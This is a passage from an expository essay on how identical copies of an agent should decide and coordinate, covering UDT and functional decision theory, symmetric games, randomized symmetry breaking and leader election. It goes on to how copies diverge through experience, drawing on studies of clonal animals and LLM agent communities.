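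One can object that step 3 wrongly treats the numbers as interchangeable. Most people would pair 1 with A and 2 with B because both pairs come in a familiar order, and would expect a copy to do the same. If an agent starts out believing that copy 2 will choose B, UDT1 gives her the right answer, but then her beliefs already contained the solution. The opposite belief would have worked equally well, and UDT1 doesn't explain how both copies come to hold the same one. Under UDT1.1, the copies only need to break ties the same way.

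Strangers don't have that advantage. If the labels were a spade and a club instead of 1 and 2, one player might think spades come first while the other thinks clubs do, and both could choose A.

*UDT1.01 The Story So Far* compares an agent's possible situations to players in one large game. Even players who all want the same result can get stuck in a poor equilibrium. Suppose two copies, one in a red room and one in a blue room, get $100 each if both press button 1, $200 each if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. A copy who expects the other to press 1 does best to press 1 too, so two copies with that expectation get $100 each. If they compare whole policies instead, they find that the best one is to press 2 in either room.

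Usually, though, there are far too many policies to compare. With two buttons and two colors there are only four. If the input consists of ten yes-or-no facts, there are 1,024 possible inputs and 2 to the power of 1,024 policies, a number with 309 digits. Real agents would have to compare only policies that depend on a few features of the input, which requires some idea of which features matter.

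Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of functional decision theory in which agents choose policies. They mention this only in a footnote because the difference doesn't matter in the cases they discuss, although it does in some other cases with several agents.

### The prisoner's dilemma in colored rooms

Dai's copies have no reason to abandon their policy after looking at their numbers, because either would lose $10 by switching alone. The prisoner's dilemma is different because the copies want incompatible things.

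Suppose the payoffs are the original ones, and the engineer tosses a fair coin to decide which copy goes in the red room and which in the blue. A copy who doesn't yet know her color is equally likely to receive the red-room payoff or the blue-room payoff, so the value of a policy to her is the average of the two.

| Policy | Red gets | Blue gets | Average before the color is known |
|---|---|---|---|
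| Cooperate in both rooms | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Defect in both rooms | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red cooperates, blue defects | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Red defects, blue cooperates | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

In advance, the best policy is to cooperate in both rooms. But suppose a copy sees that her room is blue and wants money only for herself. The best policy for her is now "red cooperates, blue defects", which pays her 3.

The copy in the red room can reason the same way with the colors exchanged. She picks "red defects, blue cooperates" because it would give her 3. Each copy then carries out her own part of the policy she picked, so both defect and each gets 1. The blue copy was counting on the red one to follow a policy that the red one had no reason to choose.

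So if two copies both judge policies after seeing their colors, neither can get the 3 she expects. One copy could get it if the shared procedure favored her color, for instance if the engineer had installed the rule "red cooperates, blue defects" before copying. The copies would still be functionally equivalent, but the one in the red room would get nothing.

### Before or after seeing the color

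A self-interested copy who knows her color could judge by the average or by what she herself will now get. Yudkowsky and Soares defend judging by the average, as she would have before learning her color. They argue that if it would be rational to commit to an action in advance, it is also rational to act as if one had. An agent who learned about the colored rooms beforehand would want to bind both copies to cooperate, since she could then expect 2 instead of 1.

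They also argue that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. Copies who judge policies after seeing their colors violate this. With their eyes shut, they would have the same input and, if they reasoned as functional decision theorists do, would get $2 each instead of the $1 each they get with their eyes open. They should therefore be willing to pay up to a dollar for blindfolds, which is odd when the information is true and free.

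However, the copy in the blue room knows that her room is blue, and she has to set this fact aside even though it affects how much she will get. Schwarz objects to a similar feature of functional decision theory in the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem. The theory treats the visible million as irrelevant and has the agent consider what would be in the box if the theory recommended one act or another.

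A more serious difficulty is that the earlier standpoint seems to lead to cooperation by giving a selfish agent unselfish aims. The average of what the two copies get is half their total, so someone who maximizes the average acts exactly like someone who cares about the total in both rooms. Such a person should cooperate whether or not the other agent is a copy.

Defenders can reply that the agent doesn't care about the other copy and counts both rooms only because she might have been in either. This is a good reply for an agent who is uncertain which room she is in. But once she has seen the walls, she knows which copy she is, and she needs some further reason to keep counting money she will never receive.

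Part of the disagreement is about what "self-interested" means for an agent that can be copied. Dai's post *Where do selfish values come from?* lists several ways to design a selfish agent. One is to write a detailed description of the agent into its aims when it is created and never change them. Another is to let its aims change as it makes observations. If the engineer uses the first design before making the copies, the description may fit both copies, and each may then want money to go to either room. Under the second design, an agent might begin by caring about both rooms and stop caring about the red one when it sees blue walls. People could call either agent selfish, but the two agents would disagree about whether to keep to the earlier policy.

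Vladimir Nesov, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, also prefers to think of the agent as the algorithm. An algorithm has no color, so the earlier standpoint is the natural one on this view. But the engineer's agents each want money for the one who presses the button, and that aim is hard to attribute to an algorithm that is in both rooms.

Carlsmith also thinks that a selfish copy who knows she is in the blue hat should cooperate, as long as her choice is still correlated closely enough with the other copy's. He reaches this conclusion by comparing acts. If the two still choose alike despite the hats, she gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, and she can work this out while knowing who she is. So in the original game, one can recommend cooperation whether or not she sets that knowledge aside.

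The two standpoints give different answers if the temptation T is 5 instead of 3. Judged in advance, the policy "red cooperates, blue defects" now averages 2.5, compared with 2 for cooperating in both rooms. The reverse policy is equally good, but if the copies break the tie in favor of this one, the agent in the red room has to press "cooperate" knowing that she will get nothing and the other copy will get 5. She would get 1 by defecting.

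A puzzle called counterfactual mugging has the same structure. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $100, but only if she would have paid on tails. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* calculates that a policy of paying is worth $45 more on average than a policy of refusing. But when the agent decides, she already knows that the coin landed tails, so paying only loses her $10.

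Carlsmith doesn't think the earlier standpoint is decisively undermined by the fact that an agent who adopts it may knowingly end up with less. He suspects that any attractive version of evidential decision theory will have to include something like that standpoint. But he is troubled that it is extremely unclear how much an agent should forget before she judges her policies. The copy in the red room could forget only her color, or she could also imagine not knowing whether she was one of the copies or the engineer who pays them. If she imagined that, she would be indifferent among all four policies, because every dollar the copies gained would be a dollar the engineer lost.

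*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes treating loyalty to an earlier policy as a way of cooperating with one's past self, rather than as part of the theory of rational choice. The recommendations stay the same but seem less strange, because few people are puzzled when someone keeps a promise even though breaking it would now benefit her more.

This seems the best way to defend the copy who cooperates in the red room and gains nothing, but it depends on her history. If the engineer explained the game to the original agent before copying her, both copies can remember wanting the arrangement when either of them might have gained from it. If they first hear of the game after seeing the walls, there was never a time when they would have agreed to it, so a copy who wants money only for herself has no earlier agreement to keep.

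## Chance, and games in which copies must act differently

The argument that copies act alike also assumes a deterministic procedure. Suppose the original agent follows the rule "toss a coin, cooperate on heads and defect on tails", and the engineer gives each of its two copies a coin. The copies follow the same rule in rooms that look exactly alike, but they press the same button only about half the time.

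If the result of the toss counts as part of the input, the agents merely have different inputs, like the two in the red and blue rooms. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) uses this description when it defines identical players as those that must give the same output whenever they receive the same input and the same random bits (digits that are each 0 or 1). If the toss doesn't count as part of the input, the procedure assigns each input a probability of cooperating instead of an act, and copies in identical circumstances share that probability.

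If each copy independently cooperates with probability p, both cooperate with probability p² and both defect with probability (1 − p)², so they make the same choice with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 0.82 when p is 0.9 and falls to 0.5 when p is 0.5.

An agent can learn about her copy from her own toss only if she is unsure of p. Suppose she thinks p is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. She then gives her copy a 0.5 chance of cooperating. If she finds herself cooperating, she concludes that p is probably 0.9, and her estimate rises to 0.82. An agent who reasons as if choosing for both copies should therefore think of herself as choosing p.

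### A game that pays for choosing differently

Suppose the engineer changes the rules and pays each agent $1 if they press different buttons and nothing if they press the same one. Researchers who train teams of AI agents call this the XOR game, where XOR is short for "exclusive or". Wei Dai's numbered copies could solve such a game by using their numbers, but these two agents have no numbers.

Deterministic copies with the same input always fail, because any reason for one to press the first button is also a reason for the other to press it. If each copy independently presses the first button with probability p, they can succeed in two ways, each with probability p(1 − p). Their total chance of success is 2p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of one half when p is one half. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*,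 use this formula to prove that two agents who share a policy cannot learn to play the game perfectly. Agents with separate policies can, because one can always press the first button while the other always presses the second.

If the engineer lets the copies toss again after each failure, they need two rounds on average to succeed, and the chance that they fail ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024.

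This depends on the tosses being independent. Computers usually produce "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a stored number, the seed. If the engineer copies the seed along with the agent, both agents get the same numbers and fail in every round.

A coin that both agents can see doesn't help either, because it gives them the same new input. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) shows that a public random signal can solve the XOR game, but its agents respond to the signal differently. For example, the first agent might press the first button on a 0 and the second button on a 1, while the second agent does the reverse. To do this, copies would need a way to tell which agent they were.

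Causal and evidential decision theory also differ in this game. A causal decision theorist who thinks her copy is equally likely to press either button is indifferent between the first button, the second button and a coin toss. If she thinks the copy is slightly more likely to press the first, she should press the second, but the copy will reason the same way and press the second too. An evidential decision theorist who is sure that her copy will decide as she does expects nothing from choosing a button outright and 50 cents from tossing a coin, so she has a clear reason to toss.

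### Why identical computers cannot elect a leader

Computer scientists know this problem from networks of processors that must choose one processor as leader, for instance to coordinate the rest. If the processors have different ID numbers, they can pick the one with the highest number. In 1980 Dana Angluin proved that in a ring of identical processors without ID numbers, no deterministic program is guaranteed to elect exactly one leader.

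*Leader election*, a chapter on distributed algorithms, gives a short proof in which processors work in rounds. In each round, every processor sends messages to its neighbors, reads what it receives and updates its state.

1. All the processors start in the same state.
2. Since they run the same program from the same state, they all send the same messages.
3. Every position in the ring is alike, so they all receive the same messages.
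4. They therefore all move to the same new state, and the next round begins as this one did.
5. If one of them ever declares itself leader, all the others do so in the same round.

In *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, Itai and Rodeh describe Angluin's argument about a ring of four processors. Processors on opposite sides of the ring are always in the same state, so the program either elects two leaders or never finishes.

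The processors may exchange as many messages as they like, so a telephone between the engineer's rooms would not make the XOR game easy. A commenter on *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories*, an online post about playing games with copies, explains that an agent with an exact copy can work out what message she would have received by asking herself what message she would send. But the shape of the network matters. In a line of three identical processors, the middle one can become leader because it alone has two neighbors.

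Itai and Rodeh solve this by giving each processor its own source of random numbers. When *a* candidates remain, each volunteers with probability 1/*a*. A sole volunteer becomes leader. If several volunteer, only they remain candidates, and if none do, all the current candidates try again. With two processors, this is the XOR game with repeated tries, so it takes two attempts on average. The average rises only to about 2.44 attempts in very large rings, although each attempt takes longer because messages must travel around the whole ring.

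No such method can guarantee a leader by a fixed deadline, because the processors' tosses might keep coming up the same. The method also requires some information about the size of the ring. In a ring of six, the first three processors might get the same tosses as the last three. Each processor would then receive the same messages as it would in a ring of three, and the program could elect two leaders.

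Two copies who can talk could also each toss a coin several times and exchange the results as binary numbers. The one with the smaller number presses the first button and the other presses the second. With ten tosses each, their numbers are equal only once in 1,024 times, and they can then fall back on one more private toss. Both copies follow the same policy, and the exchanged numbers distinguish them as Dai's labels did.

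Patil and colleagues tested a version of this on teams of AI agents that all run one learned policy. With six existing training methods, pairs of agents never succeeded at the XOR game if each took the action its policy rated highest, and succeeded half the time if they drew their actions at random from the policy's probabilities. When each agent drew a random number, showed it to the others and used the ranking to decide which teammates to pay attention to, the pairs always succeeded. Teams of three choosing among three actions also always succeeded this way, compared with at most 22 percent of the time with the existing methods.

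Adding noise inside the agents' networks, with no ranking, gave no improvement. Another existing method succeeded by having the agents act in a fixed order, but someone must then decide who goes first, which is the original problem again. The random numbers made little difference when the agents were collecting food that reappeared in random places, since the agents already saw different things. With five players and five actions, the new method failed to learn the XOR game at all. Random play succeeds less than 4 percent of the time in that game, so the agents rarely got a reward to learn from.

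### Following a die after seeing how it lands

Hofstadter (1985) describes a version of leader election in *Metamagical Themas* that allows no second attempt. A trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers and offers a billion dollars to whoever sends him a telegram, but only if exactly one of them does.

Hofstadter's solution is for each player to roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if one chosen number comes up. The chance of exactly one telegram is then about 38 percent, so each player has a little under a 2 percent chance of winning the billion. This is the best they can do if they all use the same probability.

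Many people object that a player who gets a bad roll has no chance of winning unless she sends a telegram anyway. Hofstadter answers that someone who would ignore a bad roll never really decided to follow the die. For people who doubt their willpower, he imagines a button that rolls the die and acts on the result before they can reconsider.

This explains what following a die involves, but it gives the player no reason to hold back once she has seen her roll. If the other nineteen follow their dice, there is a 38 percent chance that none of them sends a telegram, so a causal decision theorist who expects them to do so would send hers. A player who expects everyone with a bad roll to do as she does loses nothing by holding back, because if they all send telegrams, and so does anyone with a good roll, the trillionaire gets twenty telegrams and pays nobody.

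Randomizing can also raise each copy's expected payoff in a prisoner's dilemma with a large temptation payoff T, as it did slightly when T was 5. Suppose T is 6 and the other payoffs stay the same. Each copy privately rolls an ordinary die, cooperating on 1 to 4 and defecting on 5 or 6, so each cooperates with probability 2/3.

| What happens | Probability | The agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4/9 | 2 |
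| Only the agent cooperates | 2/9 | 0 |
| Only the agent defects | 2/9 | 6 |
| Both defect | 1/9 | 1 |

Her average is 8/9 + 0 + 12/9 + 1/9, or 7/3, compared with 2 if both always cooperate. If both cooperate with probability p, the average is 1 + 4p − 3p², which is highest at p = 2/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that players would do better still if they could coordinate their randomizing so that exactly one of them defected each time. With these payoffs they would average 3 each. Copies could arrange this only if something distinguished them, such as random numbers they had exchanged.

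The agent again has to decide whether to obey the die once it has landed. Suppose it tells her to cooperate. If she holds her copy's behavior fixed, she expects 4/3 from obeying and 13/3 from defecting, so a causal decision theorist defects. But suppose she thinks her copy would treat the same roll in the same way. Then if she would defect on a roll of 1 to 4, so would her copy. Both defect on a 5 or 6 anyway, so each would get 1. Obeying is worth 4/3, so she cooperates.

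If the die tells her to defect, she expects 13/3 from obeying. If both copies disobeyed such rolls, they would always cooperate and get 2. So she has a selfish reason to obey whichever way the die lands. Unlike the agent in the red room, who had to give up money for her copy, she doesn't need to put aside what she has just seen.

### Renaming one player's options

*Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* compares two games with pennies. In the matching game, two players each choose heads or tails, and each gets 1 if they choose the same side. In the mismatching game, each gets 1 if they choose different sides. Swapping the words "heads" and "tails" for only one player turns the matching game into the mismatching game.

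Game theorists usually hold that the names of the options make no difference. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trace this principle to John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. Under their own definition, two games are versions of one problem if renaming can turn one into the other, and each player's actions can be renamed separately. By that standard the two penny games are the same problem.

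The matching and mismatching games are very different for copies. In the matching game, an agent can pick heads because it comes first in the alphabet, and her copy will do the same, so they always win. In the mismatching game, they win half the time at best, and never if their random numbers are also the same. The post concludes that the reasoning is correct in both games. It argues that theories built on superrationality have to treat options differently depending on their names, although people had hoped these theories would lead rational players to a single, efficient solution.

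One participant replied that two games are equivalent only if a renaming preserves their structure, and that this renaming doesn't. The post's author answered that one can always rule out a renaming by counting whatever it changes as part of the structure. Someone could use the same reasoning to defend the view that the right choice in a prisoner's dilemma depends on sunspots. Another participant, who works on distributed computing, was not surprised by the result, because researchers in that field already treat reaching agreement and breaking symmetry as separate problems.

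A third reply was that renaming is harmless in ordinary game theory because nobody asks whether the players and their surroundings are physically alike. When they are alike, choosing differently is hard. Real players often have a signal to guide them, such as a traffic light, which works because it shows red to one driver and green to the other. The participant suggested that this could help explain why people once looked for guidance in animal entrails.

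The point about physical likeness seems right, because carrying out the renaming would change either the rooms or the rule. If the engineer swapped the button labels in one room, two agents who both looked for the word "heads" would press buttons in different positions, but their rooms would no longer be identical. If the engineer instead left the rooms alone and rewarded different choices rather than matching ones, the rooms would still be identical, but the agents would be playing by a different rule. The payoff table leaves out which button in one room corresponds to which button in the other, and copies depend on that information even though strangers may have no use for it.

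Treutlein and colleagues give an example in which shared names for the options help. Two players score only if they pull the same one of ten levers. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Players with no shared names for the nine would match only one time in nine if they picked among them at random, so they should both pull the tenth. Copies who see the levers in the same order can both pull the first of the nine and get 1.

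It isn't always obvious which of the copies' acts correspond. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) describes identical agents that meet in a symmetric situation, see the same thing from their own points of view and so choose the same action. They get stuck at a narrow doorway where one has to wait, but if they meet head-on in a wide corridor, both can step to their own right and pass safely. On a map, one has moved east and the other west, but they have still acted alike in the sense that matters for copies, because the same view led to the same bodily movement.

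The payoffs in the penny games don't distinguish heads from tails, so copies have to go by names or positions. The prisoner's dilemma is easier in this respect, because "cooperate" is the button that sends money to the other room, whatever its label. If the engineer swapped the labels in one room and told both agents, two copies who chose by what the buttons do would still both cooperate or both defect.

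## How different experiences make copies diverge

In most of the games so far, the copies chose soon after the engineer made them, before much could happen to them. Suppose the engineer instead lets two copies deal with other agents for a year, then brings them back to the two rooms. They may now press different buttons, even if the rooms look exactly alike and neither copy tosses a coin.

One possible reason is that one copy has learned a fact that the other lacks, for instance that the engineer's "cooperate" button is broken. In that case only their inputs differ. The year may also have changed how a copy decides. A copy that used to judge each partner on the evidence may have become so suspicious that it defects whatever anyone tells it. It is then no longer functionally equivalent to the other copy, and the process that led to this is called divergence. The two cases are easy to tell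 apart here, but much harder in an agent that is always learning.

### One accident in round one

Suppose an agent keeps a trust score that starts at 0. The score rises by 1 whenever a partner cooperates and falls by 2 whenever a partner defects. The agent cooperates when its score is at least 0 and defects otherwise.

The engineer makes two copies of this agent, and each plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma with its own partner. Both partners are supposed to cooperate in the first round and then repeat the agent's previous move, but one partner accidentally defects in round one. We will call the copy that meets this partner the unlucky copy and the other the lucky copy.

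| Round | Lucky copy | Its partner | Score after | Unlucky copy | Its partner | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 1 | cooperates | defects by accident | −2 |
| 2 | cooperates | cooperates | 2 | defects | cooperates | −1 |
| 3 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | defects | defects | −3 |
| 4 | cooperates | cooperates | 4 | defects | defects | −5 |
| 5 | cooperates | cooperates | 5 | defects | defects | −7 |

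The accident takes the unlucky copy's score to −2, so it defects in round 2. Its partner repeats the copy's opening move and cooperates, which raises the score to −1, still one point too low for the copy to cooperate. In round 3 the partner repeats the copy's defection. From then on both defect in every round, while the lucky copy and its partner always cooperate. With the usual payoffs, the lucky copy earns 20 over ten rounds and the unlucky copy earns 11.

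The unlucky copy's partner made only one mistake. The rest of the damage comes from a feedback loop. The copy defects, its partner defects in response, and this lowers the copy's trust, so it defects again. A similar loop keeps the lucky copy cooperating.

Whether a loop like this develops depends on details such as the agent's threshold for cooperating. If the agent cooperated whenever its score was at least −2, the unlucky copy would cooperate in round 2 despite the accident, its partner would do the same, and the score would climb. After ten rounds the copies would have scores of 10 and 7. They would stay 3 points apart for as long as they played these partners, but would never act differently.

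### When the two copies meet

With the original rule, the lucky copy has a score of 10 after ten rounds and the unlucky copy has −17. If the engineer now has them play each other once, the lucky copy cooperates and gets 0, while the unlucky copy defects and gets 3. They would have got 2 each if they had met just after the copying.

If they keep playing each other, the lucky copy cooperates six times, until its score has dropped to −2. Those six rounds raise the unlucky copy's score only to −11, so it never stops defecting. From the seventh round on, both defect, so they act alike again even though their scores are still 9 points apart.

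If they instead meet after exactly two rounds, when their scores are 2 and −1, the lucky copy cooperates, the unlucky copy defects, and both scores become 0. The copies are then in the same state again, and both cooperate from then on. If they meet after one round or three, their scores also become equal, but at −1, and both defect from then on.

This assumes the agent keeps one score for all partners. If it kept a separate score for each partner, each copy would start at 0 with the other, and both would cooperate. Their pasts would differ just as much, but the procedure would not use the parts that differ.

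### Is the score part of the procedure?

After ten rounds, we can describe the two copies in two ways. Let h be the record of everything a copy's partners have done since the copying, and let x be the question it faces today of which button to press.

If we treat the record as input, the copies have not diverged, because both compute the same function F(h, x). This function adds 1 for each cooperation in the record, subtracts 2 for each defection, and outputs "cooperate" if the total is at least 0. The copies give different answers today because their records differ.

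We can instead treat the record as part of the agent. Building each copy's record into F gives f₁ for the lucky copy and f₂ for the unlucky one. The copies give different answers to the same question x, so they are no longer functionally equivalent.

Both descriptions are correct. The first fits any two deterministic learners that started out equal, however much they have learned since, because the way they learn was fixed at the start. But it becomes empty if every event counts as input. Suppose the engineer changes "falls by 2" to "falls by 1" in one copy. If that edit counts as part of the copy's history, then nothing could ever change an agent's procedure. A sensible limit is to count what the agent perceives as input and to treat surgery, damage and faults as changes to the procedure.

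One can then test whether the procedure has changed by giving both copies the same complete record and the same question. The unlucky copy would cooperate if given the lucky copy's record. A copy the engineer had altered would sometimes answer differently from the original. For example, after one defection and one cooperation, the original rule gives a score of −1 and the altered rule gives 0.

The argument that copies act alike requires both the same procedure and the same input. When two copies have different records of their experiences, their inputs differ if the record counts as input, and their procedures differ if it counts as part of the procedure. One requirement fails either way, so an agent can't make the argument work by redescribing the record.

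As the first description shows, the copies would still act alike if they had the same record. If the lucky copy knew the unlucky copy's record, it could use its own rule to work out that the other would defect. But that forecast doesn't depend on which button the lucky copy presses, so it is no reason to cooperate.

A computer can store the score separately from the rule, so an engineer can swap two agents' scores without changing their rules. This doesn't seem possible in brains, because an animal learns partly through changes in the connections between its nerve cells and uses those same connections to decide what to do. It is therefore often more natural to say that experience has changed an animal's procedure.

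### How small differences grow

In the trust-score example, the copies could diverge only if someone made a mistake. In real life, much less might be enough. Leslie mentions chaos theory as one reason it would be extraordinarily hard to build a replica that keeps behaving like the original. In a chaotic system, the slightest difference between two situations can soon make them develop very differently. In his example, a spectator's gravitational pull would soon markedly affect the paths of billiard balls bouncing around a frictionless table.

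Differences can grow this fast because they multiply. A difference that doubles every second grows from a billionth of an inch to more than an inch in 30 seconds. The gap between the two trust scores widens more slowly, by 3 points per round from round 3 onward.

But a difference affects the choice of button only if it changes something the procedure uses. The molecules in two copies' heads might soon move quite differently while both copies still work through the payoffs and reach the same conclusion. Chaos is therefore a good reason to doubt that the copies will stay physically identical, but a weaker reason to doubt that they will make the same decision.

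Feedback between behavior and experience can also make small differences grow, and it directly affects the agent's dispositions. The introduction to *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, a study of mice, describes how an animal's behavior changes its brain, which then affects what the animal does next, so that small initial differences reinforce themselves.

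### Mice with the same genes

Biologists have looked for this kind of feedback in genetically identical animals. These animals share genes but not decision procedures, so they are not copies in the sense that matters for decision theory. Genes influence how a brain develops, but two animals with the same genes can have different brains at birth. The experiments can still show how different animals become when their heredity and surroundings are nearly the same, and whether experience widens the differences.

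Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd* reprints a 2013 paper by Freund and colleagues with explanatory notes. The researchers put 40 inbred female mice, all four weeks old, into one large enclosure with several levels, tubes and nesting boxes. For three months, 20 antennas picked up signals from a tag in each mouse. The researchers used these signals to calculate "roaming entropy", which is high for a mouse that spreads its time evenly over the enclosure and low for one that keeps to a few places.

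They divided the three months into four periods and kept a running total of each mouse's score. The variance of these totals, a measure of how far apart the mice were, was 22 times greater at the end than after the first period. Running totals spread out even when behavior stays the same. If every mouse had repeated its first score in each period, the variance would still have risen 16-fold. Stronger evidence of divergence is that a mouse's first score did not reliably predict how fast its total would rise later, so new differences had appeared and outweighed the early ones.

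By the end, the mice that roamed more widely had more new nerve cells in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. The correlation was 0.46, so differences in roaming accounted for about a fifth of the variation in new cells. At the start there was no clear correlation. How much the mice ran about did not predict the number of new cells.

A correlation between roaming and new nerve cells doesn't show which caused the other. *New neurons flatten social hierarchies* provides some evidence that the cells contribute to divergence. It reports a reanalysis of data on 44 normal mice and 37 mice that lacked a certain gene and therefore grew very few new nerve cells as adults. All the mice lived in a large system of connected cages for 85 days. The normal mice increasingly differed from one another in how they roamed, but the others did not. The missing gene might have had other effects,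 but the result fits the idea that these animals diverge partly because experience changes the mechanism that makes their decisions, and not just the information it uses.

Another experiment compared males and females of a mouse strain in which males compete by fighting over territory and females do not. According to Michigan Public's *Survival of the luckiest?* (2025), Matthew Zipple and colleagues at Cornell University released about a hundred genetically identical young mice into outdoor enclosures, in groups of about 26, and tracked them for 46 days. Every enclosure had identical areas with food and shelter.

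Some males soon controlled food and shelter, while the others were shut out. By the end, the successful males held more territory and had met about five times as many females as the others. The females all remained in about the same condition. Michael Sheehan, the senior researcher, explained that females also have good and bad days, but these don't add up over time in the same way. A male that happens to win a fight over food grows bigger and is then more likely to win the next one, much as the unlucky copy's first bad round made a second one more likely.

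The researchers did not observe which events made the males diverge, so the lucky first fight is a hypothetical example. Males and females also differ in more than how much they compete. But if small accidents alone were enough to make animals diverge, the females should have diverged too.

### Fish that differ from the first day

The mice lived in groups, so each was part of the others' surroundings. *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions* (Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf, 2017) examines what happens without company, using the Amazon molly, an all-female fish whose young are clones of their mother. The researchers separated some fish at birth and kept others in groups of four for 7 or 28 days before separating them. When the fish were seven weeks old, the researchers filmed each one swimming in an open tank four times.

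Lasting differences between individuals accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in how far the fish swam, regardless of how much time the fish had spent in company. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf had expected the fish that grew up alone to behave much alike. In *Author Correction* (2026), they reported that they had matched body sizes to the wrong fish, but their main findings held up when they repeated the analysis with the correct matches.

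The clonal fish might have been the same at birth and drifted apart through tiny differences in food, smells or temperature, or they might have been different from the start. To distinguish between these explanations, Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues photographed 26 newborn mollies in separate tanks every three seconds during the day for ten weeks (*The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, 2022). On the first day, differences between individuals already accounted for 65 percent of the variation in hourly swimming speed. These differences then widened gradually, and a fish's behavior in its first week still helped predict its behavior in its tenth.

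So the clones already differed when the experiment began. Laskowski and colleagues take the gradual widening as a sign of positive feedback, in which a difference in behavior leads to experiences that increase the difference. But a difference present at birth might also become more apparent as a fish matures, whatever its experiences. The fish may also have had different experiences in the few hours before the researchers moved them to their tanks.

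Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026), in *Born This Way*, put more weight on what happens before birth. They tracked 107 mollies for four weeks and gave some of them water from the tank of a predatory fish that was fed a small molly twice a week. The predator's scent changed the mollies' average behavior but not how much they differed from one another. A molly's swimming speed depended strongly on its mother, even though the mothers were clones too.

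This result counts against the idea that a harsh environment must make clones either more different or more alike. It is not strong evidence against feedback, because all the fish in the threatened group received the same water. The unlucky copy, by contrast, diverged because it alone met a partner who made a mistake. If both partners had made the same mistake, the two copies would have become equally distrustful.

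### Flies that can learn

In *Learning is a fundamental source of individuality*, Manna, Brea and colleagues (2026) tested whether learning itself makes individuals diverge by comparing fruit flies that had something to learn with similar flies that didn't. They used 5,632 flies from 88 genetic lines. The flies within a line were genetically identical and had grown up in the same conditions. Each fly walked around a small Y-shaped maze whose arms were lit with colored light. Half of the flies got a mild shock to the feet whenever they entered the green arm, and the other half never got a shock.

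The flies that received shocks learned to avoid green, though not very well. They spent 23.3 percent of their time there, compared with 29.9 percent for the others. Within a line, flies with nothing to learn were spread around their average in a bell curve. Among flies that could learn, the spread often had a different shape, and this difference between the two groups grew with every decision the flies made.

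Manna and colleagues explain this as a loop in which experience causes learning, and learning changes what the animal experiences next. For example, a fly that happens to walk into the green arm early may learn at once to avoid it, while its neighbor wanders for some time without learning this. Simulated flies resembled the real ones most closely when they could learn from the shocks. The researchers also checked whether the flies might have differed because some felt the shocks more than others, and found no correlation between how strongly a fly reacted to the shock and how well it did.

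Starting points still matter, even though animals with the same genes do become individuals. Sweep, Royauté and Dochtermann (2026), in *Genetic and environmental sources of behavioural individuality*, compared highly inbred crickets with ordinary ones and found about three times as much variance between individuals among the ordinary crickets. In crickets, at least, shared genes keep animals a good deal more alike. Hassan (2026), in *How experience shapes individuality*, a commentary on the fly experiment, writes that animals with almost no genetic variation differ in behavior no less than genetically varied ones do. Given the cricket results, that is too strong as a general rule.

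### Agents that share a language model

Software agents come closer than clones to having the same decision procedure. A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to continue the text it receives. Several agents can run on one model, each with its own instructions and memory file. The model is the same function for all of them, but its input includes each agent's instructions and memories.

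In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (2024), Takata, Masumori and Ikegami placed ten such agents on a 50-by-50 grid. The agents started with no personality or memories and differed only in name and position. In each of 100 steps, every agent sent a message to any others nearby, wrote a new summary of its situation to serve as its memory, and chose where to move. They all ran on Llama 2, a small model from 2023.

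The researchers gave the agents a personality questionnaire, the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, at the start and again after 100 steps. Nine of the ten agents first tested as the same type. In the second test, the agents fell into five types, none of which was the original shared type. When the researchers kept the agents from receiving one another's messages, fewer types appeared.

The agents' memories suggest how this happened. The grid was empty, but in step 10 one agent mentioned a hidden treasure. Others nearby took up the idea, and by step 100 the first agent's memory described an alliance of ten agents searching for it. The first agent had made up the treasure, then heard about it from other agents, and what it heard influenced what it did next.

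The personality types are weak evidence of how much the agents diverged, because the questionnaire assigns each agent to one of 16 categories and a small change in answers can move an agent from one to another. The model's word choice is also partly random, so two agents with identical input could have begun to differ for that reason alone. The comparison with agents that received no messages is some evidence that interaction adds to the differences.

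In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) used a newer model and a design more directly relevant to copies. They gave 50 agents different characters and let them post, chat and send private messages freely. They then ran the same simulation ten times from the same starting point, so each agent in effect had ten copies with separate experiences.

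In every world, the agents contacted many others at first, and their communication then narrowed to a few lasting pairs. Two agents who had been in contact for seven hours in a row had about a 90 percent chance of continuing into the next hour. A pair that had fallen silent had a little over a 1 percent chance of starting again in a given hour. Like the two trust-score copies, pairs tended to end up in one of two lasting states, either in contact or silent.

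But copies that went through different events were still sometimes drawn to the same companions. Pairs that formed in at least four of the ten worlds were 1.9 times as common as one would expect from how sociable each agent was. Alisch and colleagues found this only for the main combination of model and characters, not for the others they tried.

Alisch and colleagues also swapped the memories of an agent with a strongly authoritarian character with those of each of twenty ordinary agents, which is possible with trust scores but not with brains. They then gave the resulting agents personality tests. An agent that kept its character but received another's memories moved about 60 percent of the way toward that other agent. Swapping the characters and keeping the memories had almost as large an effect. In a running world, an agent restarted with another's memories and conversations behaved like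 that other agent from its next turn on.

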